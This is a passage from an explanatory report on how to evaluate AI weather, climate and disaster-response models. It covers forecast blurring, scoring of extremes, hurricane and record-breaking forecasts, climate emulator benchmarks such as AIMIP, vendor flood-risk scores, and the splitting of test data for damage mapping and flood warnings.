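Moldovan and colleagues found this blurring in AIFS Single. The model forecast too few rainfalls above 10 mm, which they attribute partly to squared error and partly to the model's coarse grid. It also forecast too many half-cloudy skies, though real skies are usually clear or overcast. Training on longer chains of steps blurs the output further, because the weather is less certain further ahead. Some developers do this aggressively to improve their headline scores, while ECMWF chose a compromise. A weather service that picked a model by root mean square error alone could easily end up with the blurriest one.

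Newer AI models avoid much of the problem by producing ensembles. Their developers train them differently, for example on the CRPS, so that each member can be sharp and the spread between members shows the uncertainty. AIFS ENS, the ECMWF model among the four running examples, is one of these.

### Scoring extremes fairly

A test of extremes that measures errors only on record-breaking days favours any model that predicts records too often, because that model's false alarms fall on days the test leaves out. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*.

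A threshold-weighted CRPS uses every day but counts only the part of the forecast beyond a chosen threshold. To calculate it for heat, replace every forecast or observed temperature below the threshold with the threshold itself, then work out the CRPS as usual. Suppose the record in the example is 40 °C, so that a quarter of days break it. Four ways of forecasting would score as follows:

| Forecast | Average squared error | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days | Threshold-weighted CRPS, record days only |
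|---|---|---|---|
| Always 39 °C | 5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| One of the four temperatures at random | 10 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Always 42 °C | 14 | 1.50 | 0 |
| An ensemble with all four temperatures | 5 (for its average) | 0.38 | 1.13 |

The forecast that is always 42 °C looks perfect on record days but is the worst of the four forecasts over all days. The ensemble, which gives the correct probabilities, is the best over all days.

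A test's threshold for extreme weather should match the decision the forecast will inform. *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026) describes ECMWF's scorecards for extremes, which can use two kinds of threshold. One is based on each station's own climate and finds weather that is rare for the place. The other is a fixed amount, such as 50 mm of rain in a day, and finds weather that does damage anywhere. A national weather service could use its own warning levels.

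### AIFS on average and in extreme temperatures

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, beats its physics-based model, IFS, on most measures, with medium-range errors 5% to 15% lower, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, AIFS is as accurate as IFS up to a day further ahead, so a five-day AIFS forecast can be about as good as a four-day IFS forecast. These gains are large for a field where a normal upgrade improves scores by a few percent.

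They are also averages over very large areas. Gascón, in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, gives the average error at individual stations for winter forecasts three days ahead:

| Station | AIFS | IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Flat land, 383 m above sea level | 1.26 °C too warm | 0.61 °C too cold |
| Valley, 283 m | 4.95 °C too warm | 1.85 °C too warm |
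| Mountain top, 2,511 m | 1.41 °C too cold | 4.56 °C too cold |

On calm, clear nights, cold air drains into valleys and collects there. AIFS missed this at the valley station, where its midnight forecasts were 5.31 °C too warm, compared with 0.59 °C for IFS. If AIFS forecast 3 °C there for midnight, the actual temperature would on average be about −2 °C, cold enough for a wet road to ice over.

AIFS was much better than IFS on the mountain top, even though its grid spacing is about 31 km, compared with 9 km for IFS. It also beat an experimental 4.4 km version of IFS, which was 3.17 °C too cold there, so the coarser grid may not explain AIFS's errors. Gascón suggests that training on ERA5 corrects some of the biases in IFS.

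On flat land in Europe, AIFS forecast extreme cold better than IFS, mainly because it gave far fewer false alarms. In mountainous areas, it caught slightly more extreme heat events than IFS but gave many more false alarms. A weather service therefore can't assume that a 5% to 15% improvement applies to its own valleys or to the temperatures at which it issues warnings.

Forecasters can correct some of these errors after the model has run. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, reports that the bureau's existing correction system, unchanged, improved AIFS forecasts about as much as it improved physics-based ones. A constant bias is easy to remove, but the valley error is harder to correct because it depends on the wind, the cloud and the time of day.

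### Case studies and running the two models side by side

Case studies show forecasters what a model does in weather they remember. AIFS forecast the record-breaking January 2025 snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than IFS did, even though heavy snow is so rare there that the training data contained nothing similar. When Storm Harry struck the central Mediterranean in January 2026, a test version of the upgraded AIFS forecast waves above 8 metres south of Sicily, where a buoy measured about 8 metres. However, ECMWF chose these cases, and a few successes cannot show how often a model fails.

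Looking at individual maps can also reveal faults that don't show up in scores. An early version of AIFS forecast negative rainfall in some places. In others, it forecast more rain from convection (rising warm air) than total rain. ECMWF built limits into the model to prevent both. Retraining without the limit on total rainfall showed that this limit accounted for most of the improvement in the rain forecasts. The 2026 upgrade made AIFS Single's pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics much more realistic, but this hardly changed its scores.

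The last test is to run the model on live data. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and made it operational in February 2025. This resembled a silent trial in medicine, except that ECMWF published the forecasts, so anybody could compare them with IFS and with the observed weather. A committee of national weather services later reviewed the model's first months in service. It noted better temperature and wind forecasts, especially over Europe, and fewer sudden changes from one run to the next. It also noted that AIFS predicted tropical cyclones to be weaker than they were.

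A passed test applies only to the combination of model and input data that was tested. Before its May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF ran the old version of AIFS on analyses from the new version of IFS, and AIFS's errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%. ECMWF then retrained AIFS on several months of the new analyses, which fixed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

### The US weather service's AI models

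The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US National Weather Service, put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. All three build on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that NOAA trained further on its own analyses. NOAA (2025) gives their strengths and weaknesses:

| System | What it produces | Reported strength | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
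| AIGFS | One forecast, up to 16 days ahead | Better tracks for tropical cyclones; uses 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based model | Worse cyclone intensity than the physics-based model |
| AIGEFS | 31 forecasts | Skill comparable to the physics-based ensemble with 9% of the computing | The range of outcomes needs improvement |
| HGEFS | Those 31 plus 31 physics-based forecasts | Beats both ensembles on most major measures | Cyclone intensity still needs work |

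The announcement is inconsistent about AIGEFS. It calls the system's skill "comparable" to that of the physics-based ensemble, but also reports early results in which AIGEFS extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. Forecasters would need scores for particular variables and regions to know what to expect.

The hybrid is a sensible design because an AI model and a physics-based model tend to make different mistakes, so each can cover outcomes that the other misses. This matters when the AI ensemble's range is a known weakness. But part of the hybrid's advantage may come from having twice as many members. "Fair" versions of the CRPS correct for this, and a tester should use them when comparing ensembles of different sizes.

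### Hurricane tracks and intensity

AI models have been most impressive at predicting where hurricanes will go. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that, up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific than any other publicly available model. Its five-day track errors there were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center. It also beat the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025.

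These were live forecasts, so the developers cannot have trained or tuned the model on the storms in the test. The result is more striking because the official forecasters have used DeepMind's output as one of their sources since 2025. Official forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy by changing their track gradually, so that people can plan around it. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell, by contrast, jumped from run to run.

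A storm's intensity is harder to predict because it depends on processes near the storm's centre that are too small for a coarse grid to resolve. In 2026, DeepMind's intensity forecasts were roughly as good as the official ones. A method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested AIFS Single on storms from 2025 and found that its winds were on average almost 29 knots (about 54 km/h) too weak. They then trained a second, smaller model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to correct the first. On the 2025 storms, this cut the bias to about 2 knots and the average error to around 11 knots. These results were similar to those of DeepMind's model and, in the regions where they could compare them, the official forecasts.

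For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the correction reduced the error from about 70 knots to about 23, which can still be the difference between a Category 1 hurricane and a Category 3. Errors are most dangerous for these storms because people have little time to react. Maier-Gerber and colleagues had not yet put the correction into a real-time system or applied it in full to the AIFS ensemble, which forecasters rely on more than the single run. Until they do, forecasters should expect the ensemble to make hurricanes too weak.

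Forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm in early October 2026, showed the same contrast. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry reports an evaluation by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Both organisations' AI ensembles predicted the track much better than their physics-based ones.

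An evacuation plan for Isaias based on the physics-based forecasts would have focused on the wrong stretch of coast. But the director of the National Hurricane Center told NPR that DeepMind's model was less accurate than the official forecast on the storm's strength (Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Isaias is also only one storm. DeepMind also tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 to 2025. The model's forecasts of track, intensity and size gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*.

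### Weather beyond the historical record

A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in its data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on thousands of local records for heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by more. Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, according to KIT (2026).

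Other researchers accept the measurements but dispute the explanation. Training minimised squared error for GraphCast and absolute error for Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Both methods lead a model to forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes, like the forecast of 39 °C in the example. The physics-based run is one possible outcome, like the temperature picked at random. That random pick is more accurate than the average on record days but less accurate over all days, though both contain the same information. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast of the average would fall further short as records became more extreme.

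There is some evidence that blurring is the cause. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that GraphCast's forecasts of US heat waves were too cool both in years it was trained on and in later years. If unfamiliar weather were the main problem, the model should have done better on the heat waves it had trained on.

Three studies from 2026 tried to make the comparison fairer. In one, Biegert and colleagues used one statistical method to turn each model's single forecasts for 2020 into probabilities and then applied threshold-weighted scores. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. But the method fits the probabilities to the same data it scores them on, so the results show how good the forecasts could be after correction, which is better than users would get in practice.

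Wessel and colleagues compared how well two AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast heat in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

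The gap was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where 62% to 63% of records were hotter than every physics-based member's forecast and 50% to 52% were hotter than every AI member's. A standard statistical correction also reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16% when the researchers used the operational analysis as the truth. Much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness was therefore fixable, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes.

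Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, with ERA5 as the truth. Their threshold-weighted scores for records, compared with the physics-based ensemble, were:

| Records | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% better | 2% to 10% better |
| Cold | 34% to 41% better | 9% to 17% better |
| Wind | Three models 16% to 19% better, one 29% worse | Three models better, one worse |

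For winds far beyond the record, two of the three better models lost their advantage at ten days.

A better score does not always mean a better forecast of record-breaking events. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement from the model WeatherNext 2 came from cases in which no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms, which is useful, but was hardly any better when a record was broken. For cold far beyond the record, it roughly halved the error on the events that happened. The most extreme heat category had only 28 cases, many of which may have come from the same few heat waves, so it is weak evidence either way.

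A more direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. In 2025, Sun and colleagues retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. It forecast everyday weather about as well as before but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Versions trained on strong storms in other oceans had some skill. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a record temperature for London can be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, and a global model has many such days in its training data. Weather that is unprecedented everywhere is harder to forecast.

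For heat and cold, the claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records is now too strong, at least for ensembles. The evidence for wind is mixed, and none of the three studies tested AI ensembles on record rainfall. Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles too, according to Physics World. The original finding still matters to anyone who relies on a single forecast from an AI model trained on squared or absolute error, such as AIFS Single, because that forecast will usually underestimate how extreme a record-breaking day will be.

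## Testing AI climate models for conditions nobody has observed

Nobody can check a climate projection in time to act on it, so developers have to test AI climate models indirectly. Scores for short forecasts are a poor guide because a climate model may run for a century on its own output. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* warns that smaller errors in short forecasts do not guarantee that a model will simulate the climate's response to rising carbon dioxide more accurately.

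### Emulators, hybrids and added detail

One of the three main ways developers use AI in climate modelling is to replace the whole atmospheric model with a neural network, called a full emulator. One such emulator, ACE2, has no equations of motion and can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. NVIDIA's cBottle is also a full emulator, but it generates separate snapshots of the atmosphere for a given pattern of sea-surface temperatures instead of stepping forward in time.

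Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the physical equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation.

The third use is downscaling, which adds local detail to a coarse projection. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026), for example, increases the resolution of output from LUCIE, a small emulator whose grid is too coarse for regional planning. Downscaling can show how a mountain range affects rainfall, but if the coarse model places storms in the wrong part of the continent, the detailed map will usually show them there too.

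### Stability and conservation

A model must first keep running. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2* that about a third of NeuralGCM's early simulations became unstable within 30 years. NeuralGCM's users now hold the average air pressure fixed to prevent this. ACE2 was more stable, but its 1,000-year run repeated the same sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels every year.

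Small errors also build up over a long run. If a model gained 0.001% of its water at every six-hour step, the water in its atmosphere would double in less than 50 years. ACE2 has built-in constraints that conserve dry air and moisture exactly, but it does not conserve energy exactly. This is a serious gap because global warming comes from a small energy imbalance. The Earth emits about 240 watts per square metre and currently absorbs only about 1 watt more than that, so a 1% error would be larger than the imbalance.

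*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes pass marks for basic physics. A model's water and energy budgets must balance within set tolerances. When carbon dioxide quadruples, land must warm more than ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average. Doubling carbon dioxide must eventually warm the planet by 1 to 7 °C. That range is deliberately wide, so passing shows only that a model isn't badly broken.

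### The AI Model Intercomparison Project

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gives developers a common test, based on one that physics-based modellers have used since 1989. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for eight models from six groups. The developers were supposed to train only on the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2014. Each model ran five simulations of the atmosphere from 1978 to 2024, using observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period, although one model, DLESyM, had trained on the first 18 months of that period.

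The organisers did not let the models use carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and memorise when each El Niño happened.

Most of the AI models matched ERA5's average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model from NOAA, but they had an advantage because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not. They also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well, but they differed widely on warming.

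Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, looked more closely at those trends. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. Most simulations from physics-based models showed warming of 0.63 to 1.06 °C, while the AIMIP simulations ranged from 0.28 °C of cooling to 1.18 °C of warming. NeuralGCM followed the observed warming closely. AIMIP's version of ACE2 barely warmed, and MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, cooled slightly. In the test decade, land temperatures in these two models and cBottle were 0.85 to 1.1 °C too low on average.

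A model can also match the past without having learned what caused it. Winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. The correlation between cBottle's simulated winds and observed winds was 0.98 up to 2014 and −0.1 afterwards. Sea temperatures do not drive this cycle, so cBottle had probably memorised it.

Carbon dioxide causes a similar problem in the original ACE2, which does use it as an input. When Baxter and colleagues held carbon dioxide constant but let the oceans warm as observed, the land in ACE2's simulation stopped warming. In a comparable experiment with physics-based models, the land still warmed about two-thirds as much as before, because warmer seas heat the land too. ACE2's training had tied land warming to carbon dioxide, although most of it comes from the oceans in physics-based models. This makes no difference while carbon dioxide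 and ocean temperatures rise together, as they did throughout the training data. But if carbon dioxide levelled off while the oceans went on warming, ACE2 would probably predict land temperatures that were too low.

### Warming the oceans by 2 °C and 4 °C

Researchers can test a model beyond the historical record by adding 2 or 4 °C to the sea surface temperature everywhere. No observations of such a world exist, so they compare the model's output with physics-based models and with theory. One well-understood prediction is that land should warm more than the sea, largely because it is drier.

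In AIMIP, DLESyM and the higher-resolution version of NeuralGCM produced results fairly close to CM4's. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen simulated warming but not the extra warming over land. ACE2, cBottle and MD-1.5 simulated cooling over parts of the land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible.

One possible cause is how developers fill in sea temperature over land, where it has no value. For cBottle and MD-1.5 they used a constant, which stayed the same when the seas warmed. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the ArchesWeather models also used a constant and did not cool, while ACE2 cooled without one.

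Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, ran the 2 °C test on earlier versions of three of the models and compared these versions with AM4, the atmospheric part of CM4. The last column shows how much more rain fell in the tropics on the wettest one day in 1,000.

| Model | Type | Warming over land | Increase in extreme rain per °C |
|---|---|---|---|
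| ACE2 | Full emulator | Some land warmed and some cooled | 3.1% |
| cBottle | Full emulator | Too little extra warming | 4.5% |
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Close to AM4, but too little near the poles | 3.8% |
| AM4 | Physics-based | More than over the sea | 4.6% |

The AI models did better on rain than on land temperature. Zhang and Merlis suggest that this is because warm air can hold more moisture, a relationship that a model can learn from today's weather. Some of the agreement, though, came from errors that cancelled each other out. In some of the AI models, heavy rain set in too readily as the air became moister, but in all of them it increased too little in the moistest air.

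In cBottle, the warmer planet also took in more energy than it gave off. In reality, a warmer planet gives off more heat, which eventually stops the warming. NeuralGCM's better results suggest that its physical core helps. But the model cooled the stratosphere far too much, so including some physics does not guarantee a realistic response everywhere.

### Perfect-model tests

In a perfect-model test, a physics-based simulation stands in for the real world. The AI learns only from the simulation's past and then has to predict its future, which the testers already have.

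*ClimateBench v2.0* uses three physics-based models for this test because an AI might succeed on one by luck. Doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms CESM2 by about 5.2 °C, MPI-ESM by 3.6 °C and GISS ModelE2 by 2.3 °C. An AI that predicted each model's future from its past would show that it can tell a sensitive climate from an insensitive one. Only the CESM2 test is compulsory, so it is worth checking how many tests an AI has passed.

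Downscaling can be tested in the same way. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (2026) trains the AI on a detailed regional simulation of 1961 to 1980, then scores it on 2041 to 2060. In this test, the AI's input is a blurred version of the regional simulation's own output. A planner would normally have only a coarse global model with its own errors, so results in practice are likely to be worse.

*Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) uses a perfect-model test to check a method before applying it to the real world. The researchers trained an emulator on one climate model's simulations of the past and future, then adjusted it using only a second, more detailed model's simulations of the past. The corrections to extreme rainfall still worked in the second model's warmer future, even for unprecedented events. The researchers then adjusted the emulator to ERA5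 and projected real rainfall. The design is good, but it assumes that the gap between a model and the real world behaves like the gap between two models.

### Inherited errors

Many emulators are trained on a physics-based model's simulations of future climates as well as past ones. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, trained a version of ACE2 on simulations with different levels of carbon dioxide. It accurately reproduced the physics-based model's response, even when carbon dioxide rose gradually, a scenario it had not trained on. Zhang and Merlis note that this training also gave ACE2 the extra warming over land that it had lacked.

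An emulator can accurately reproduce a climate model and still be wrong about the real climate. Perfect emulators of CESM2 and GISS ModelE2 would each match the original model, yet the CESM2 emulator would show more than twice as much warming. Simulations of the last ice age have helped researchers trace CESM2's high sensitivity to flaws in its treatment of clouds. An emulator trained on CESM2 would inherit that sensitivity but contain no cloud equations for researchers to inspect.

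Emulators can also fail to reproduce some of the parent model's behavior. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that land conditions persisted less from one part of the summer to the next in the emulator than in the parent model. An emulator with this fault could get the number of hot days right but underestimate how long hot spells last.

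### Tuning in physics-based models

Supporters of AI models can fairly reply that physics-based models also contain approximations fitted to data. Their grids are too coarse to represent individual clouds, so modellers use simplified formulas and adjust them to match observations. Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that this adjustment increasingly risks overfitting the models to today's climate. They also found that every physics-based model they scored underestimated the recent growth in the Earth's energy imbalance by about half. Baxter and colleagues report that the upper tropical atmosphere warms almost twice as much in physics-based models as in ERA5.

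Disagreement with AM4 is therefore not always an error. If NeuralGCM gives 3.8% more extreme rain per degree and AM4 gives 4.6%, nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth. A prediction that land will cool is different, because it contradicts theory, observations and physics-based models. Physics-based models also have an advantage even though they are tuned, because the laws of motion and energy will still hold in a warmer world, while statistical patterns in past weather might not.

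The real climate offers some independent evidence. Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve observations from 2015 onwards for testing. In an idealised experiment, adding a decade of such observations to the earlier record halved the variance of the estimated warming by 2050. They also require a simulation of the last ice age, when the world was 5 to 7 °C colder. Evidence from that time is indirect, such as pollen and the chemistry of sea-floor sediments, but it comes from nature rather than from another model. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) has begun to test ocean emulators on ancient climates.

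### Sizing a storm drain

Suppose a town is replacing a storm drain, and the new one should last until 2080. It has to cope with the heaviest day of rain expected in 50 years, which is 100 mm in today's climate. An engineer could use one AI model to estimate the 2080 figure, get 118 mm and design the drain for 120 mm.

This would ignore several kinds of uncertainty. Future warming depends partly on emissions, which are a matter of policy, so it may be best to repeat the calculation for each emissions scenario. Models also give different results for rain. With 3 °C of warming, ACE2's increase of 3.1% per degree would turn 100 mm into 110 mm, while 7% per degree, roughly the rate at which air's capacity for moisture grows, would give 123 mm. Even today's figure is uncertain, because a 40-year rainfall record has a 45% chance of containing no 50-year storm.

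The engineer should carry the whole range through each step, from warming to rainfall, water flow and flood damage, and only then choose a size. In this invented example, each drain's cost includes construction and any flood damage over its lifetime:

| 50-year storm in 2080 | Probability | 105 mm drain | 120 mm drain | 135 mm drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 mm | 30% | $10 million | $11 million | $12.5 million |
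| 120 mm | 50% | $20 million | $11 million | $12.5 million |
| 135 mm | 20% | $40 million | $21 million | $12.5 million |
| Average cost | | $21 million | $13 million | $12.5 million |

The largest drain has the lowest average cost, even though there is an 80% chance that a smaller one would be enough. The evacuation rule from the flood-warning example applies here. Moving from the middle size to the largest costs $1.5 million and could avoid $10 million of damage, so the upgrade is worthwhile if the probability of the worst case is above 15%.

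Nobody can check whether that probability is 20%, so the engineer should try other values. At 10%, the middle drain would be cheaper. The choice therefore depends on how likely the most extreme outcome is, and a model that predicts too small an increase in heavy rain would underestimate that probability. A day of computing with ACE2 would produce about thirty 50-year storms, but if its response to warming is too weak, extra runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The engineer needs results from several kinds of model, including physics-based ones. If the choice is still close, the town could dig a trench with room for a second pipe.

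An AI model is also unlikely to make the range much narrower. *GCMagicc v1* found that a simplified version of its emulator could not narrow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's ranges for warming by the end of the century. A supplier that offers a much narrower range should have to explain where the extra certainty came from.

### Whether commercial risk scores agree

Official flood maps are often of little use for judging future risk. *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (2022) points out that the US government's maps, which are used for planning and insurance, leave out future climate change and do not describe uncertainty. Many banks, investors and home buyers turn instead to companies that sell risk scores for individual addresses.

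These scores often disagree. GARP's *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), from an association of financial risk managers, compared 13 vendors on the same 100 properties. Some vendors rated a property as highly exposed to flooding while others found no exposure. Different emissions assumptions do not explain this, because the study used a single high-emission scenario.

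Steinberg (2026), in *Why Vendors Disagree*, asked seven vendors to rank the hazards at three properties. No two vendors agreed on the top two hazards across the properties. One reported wildfire risk at a Singapore warehouse surrounded by industrial land with almost nothing to burn. Six vendors also assessed flooding at 11 points on a toll road near Paris. They all agreed about one point, 28 metres from the Seine, but over the whole road their agreement was no better than chance. Steinberg counted any depth above zero as a flood, so a vendor that predicted a millimetre of water would have been counted as disagreeing with one that predicted none. This threshold probably exaggerates the differences but is unlikely to account for all of them.

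Scores are more consistent over large areas. Dusseau (2026) cites a comparison of the vendors XDI and Jupiter Intelligence that found similar results for whole states but systematic differences for single properties. Some of these differences arise because the vendors' scores measure different things. As CarbonPlan explains, XDI's score reflects the share of a property's value at risk, while Jupiter's reflects measures such as flood depth. Dusseau also cites a study in which two flood models of Los Angeles agreed only about a quarter of the time on which properties were at risk.

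It is hard to tell whether machine learning makes the scores better or worse. GARP and Steinberg both keep the vendors' results anonymous, so readers cannot compare vendors that use machine learning with those that do not. First Street's *Flood Model Methodology* lists elevation, climate, distance from water, flood defences and past floods among the inputs to its score. A buyer would still need to ask which parts of the calculation use machine learning and how the company tested them.

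The property site Zillow has removed its climate-risk ratings. Carrier Management (2025) argues that such ratings, though far from perfect, are much better than official maps that are often out of date. That may be true, but agreement between vendors would not prove it, because several could rely on the same faulty elevation map. A better test is to take a recent storm that a vendor did not use to build its model, and compare the vendor's present-day scores for addresses that flooded with its scores for nearby addresses that stayed dry. If the scores do not differ between the two groups, they are a poor basis for a decision about 2050.

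## Testing AI tools for disaster response

A tool for disaster response nearly always has to work on an event unlike those in its training data, but many published scores come from easier tests. A buyer should find out which events and places a test covered, how many days without a disaster it included, and whether anyone has used the tool when the network was down.

### Splitting data by event and place

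Suppose a satellite photographs a town after a hurricane, and a developer cuts the picture into 1,000 tiles. If the developer trains a model on 800 tiles chosen at random and tests it on the other 200, nearly every test tile will border a training tile. Neighbouring tiles share the same roofing materials, light and storm. The model can therefore score well by learning what damage looked like in that town, but this may not help it assess damage in another town.

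Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*. They trained eight models to find damaged buildings in free satellite images, first with a random split of the data and then with a split that kept whole disasters out of training. ChangeMamba, the best model on the random split, did worse than a simpler one on new disasters. Scores also fell on the second split, but part of the fall may come from harder cases, since the two splits tested different disasters. The change in ranking matters more, because a buyer who relied on the random split would have chosen the wrong model.

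The gap was larger in the BRIGHT Challenge, a 2026 competition. Entrants had to outline every building and classify it as intact, damaged or destroyed, using a photograph from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, report that the best score on familiar disasters was 0.513 out of 1. On two disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, a different team had the best score, 0.182.

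| Images and model | Familiar disasters | New disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Free satellite images: ChangeMamba | 0.800 | 0.655 |
| Free satellite images: simpler model | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| BRIGHT: leader on familiar disasters | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| BRIGHT: organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |

The two tests use different scoring rules, so only scores from the same test are comparable. In BRIGHT, a building counts as correct only if the model gets both its outline and its damage class right.

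*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recommends that each combination of region and disaster appear in the training set or the test set, but not both. The same principle applies to other tools. If ten people phone about one motorway crash, for example, all ten calls should go in the same set.

Buyers should also ask for a separate score for each type of disaster. Even with the random split, Dietrich and colleagues' simpler model found none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico, where the damaged buildings were small and scattered. With the same split, it scored 0.956 for damage from a wildfire in Santa Rosa, California.

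### Flood forecasts

The best way to test a flood model is to run it on past periods, using the rainfall forecasts available at the time, and compare its output with river gauge readings. Testers can hold out later years to measure how well the model predicts rivers in its training data, or hold out whole gauges to measure how well it predicts rivers outside that data. A county whose river has no gauge needs the second kind of test.

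*AIFL* (2026) tests a global river-flow model on later years at known gauges and reports a median score of 0.66. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) splits 480 gauges into two halves, trains a model on each half and tests it on the other, for a median of 0.595. Both use versions of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation r between forecast and observed flow, the ratio α of their variability and the ratio β of their averages:

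KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

A perfect forecast scores 1. If a forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the measured flow, varies 20% too little and has an average flow 10% too high, it scores 1 − √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.7. That would be higher than both models' median scores, but the forecast might still put flood peaks too low to trigger a warning.

AIFL's test was also easier than real use in one respect. The model forecasts ten days ahead, but the testers gave it a rainfall forecast for each of those days that was made only one day before. In real use, the rainfall forecast for a week ahead would be much less certain.

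Scores for flood events are lower than scores for everyday flow. At the gauges it had never seen, the second model had an average F1 score of 0.200 for floods. F1 combines hits, misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A model that caught 2 of 10 floods and gave 8 false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.2, and so would one that caught 5 of 10 and gave 35 false alarms. A county might reject the first for missing too many floods and the second for giving too many false alarms, so it should ask for hits and false alarms separately. The score can also penalize useful forecasts, since a forecast peak slightly below the flood threshold counts as a miss.

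Developers often advertise lead time. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) says that Google's models predict urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead and river floods up to seven days ahead. Those figures are maximums, so a county that needs 12 hours to evacuate should ask how many floods the model caught at least 12 hours ahead, and how many false alarms it gave with that much notice.

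### Wildfire detection and the number of images

A thousand cameras that each send one image a minute produce 1.44 million images a day. If the smoke-detection software has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it will raise 144 false alarms a day. The mammogram tool in the first section could still be useful despite wrongly flagging 5% of healthy women, but the same rate on this camera network would produce 72,000 false alarms a day.

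Errors in consecutive images are usually not independent, because a fog bank that the software mistakes for smoke at 7:00 will probably still be there at 7:01. If they were independent, requiring smoke in two consecutive images would almost eliminate false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports false alarms from fog in a forest, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

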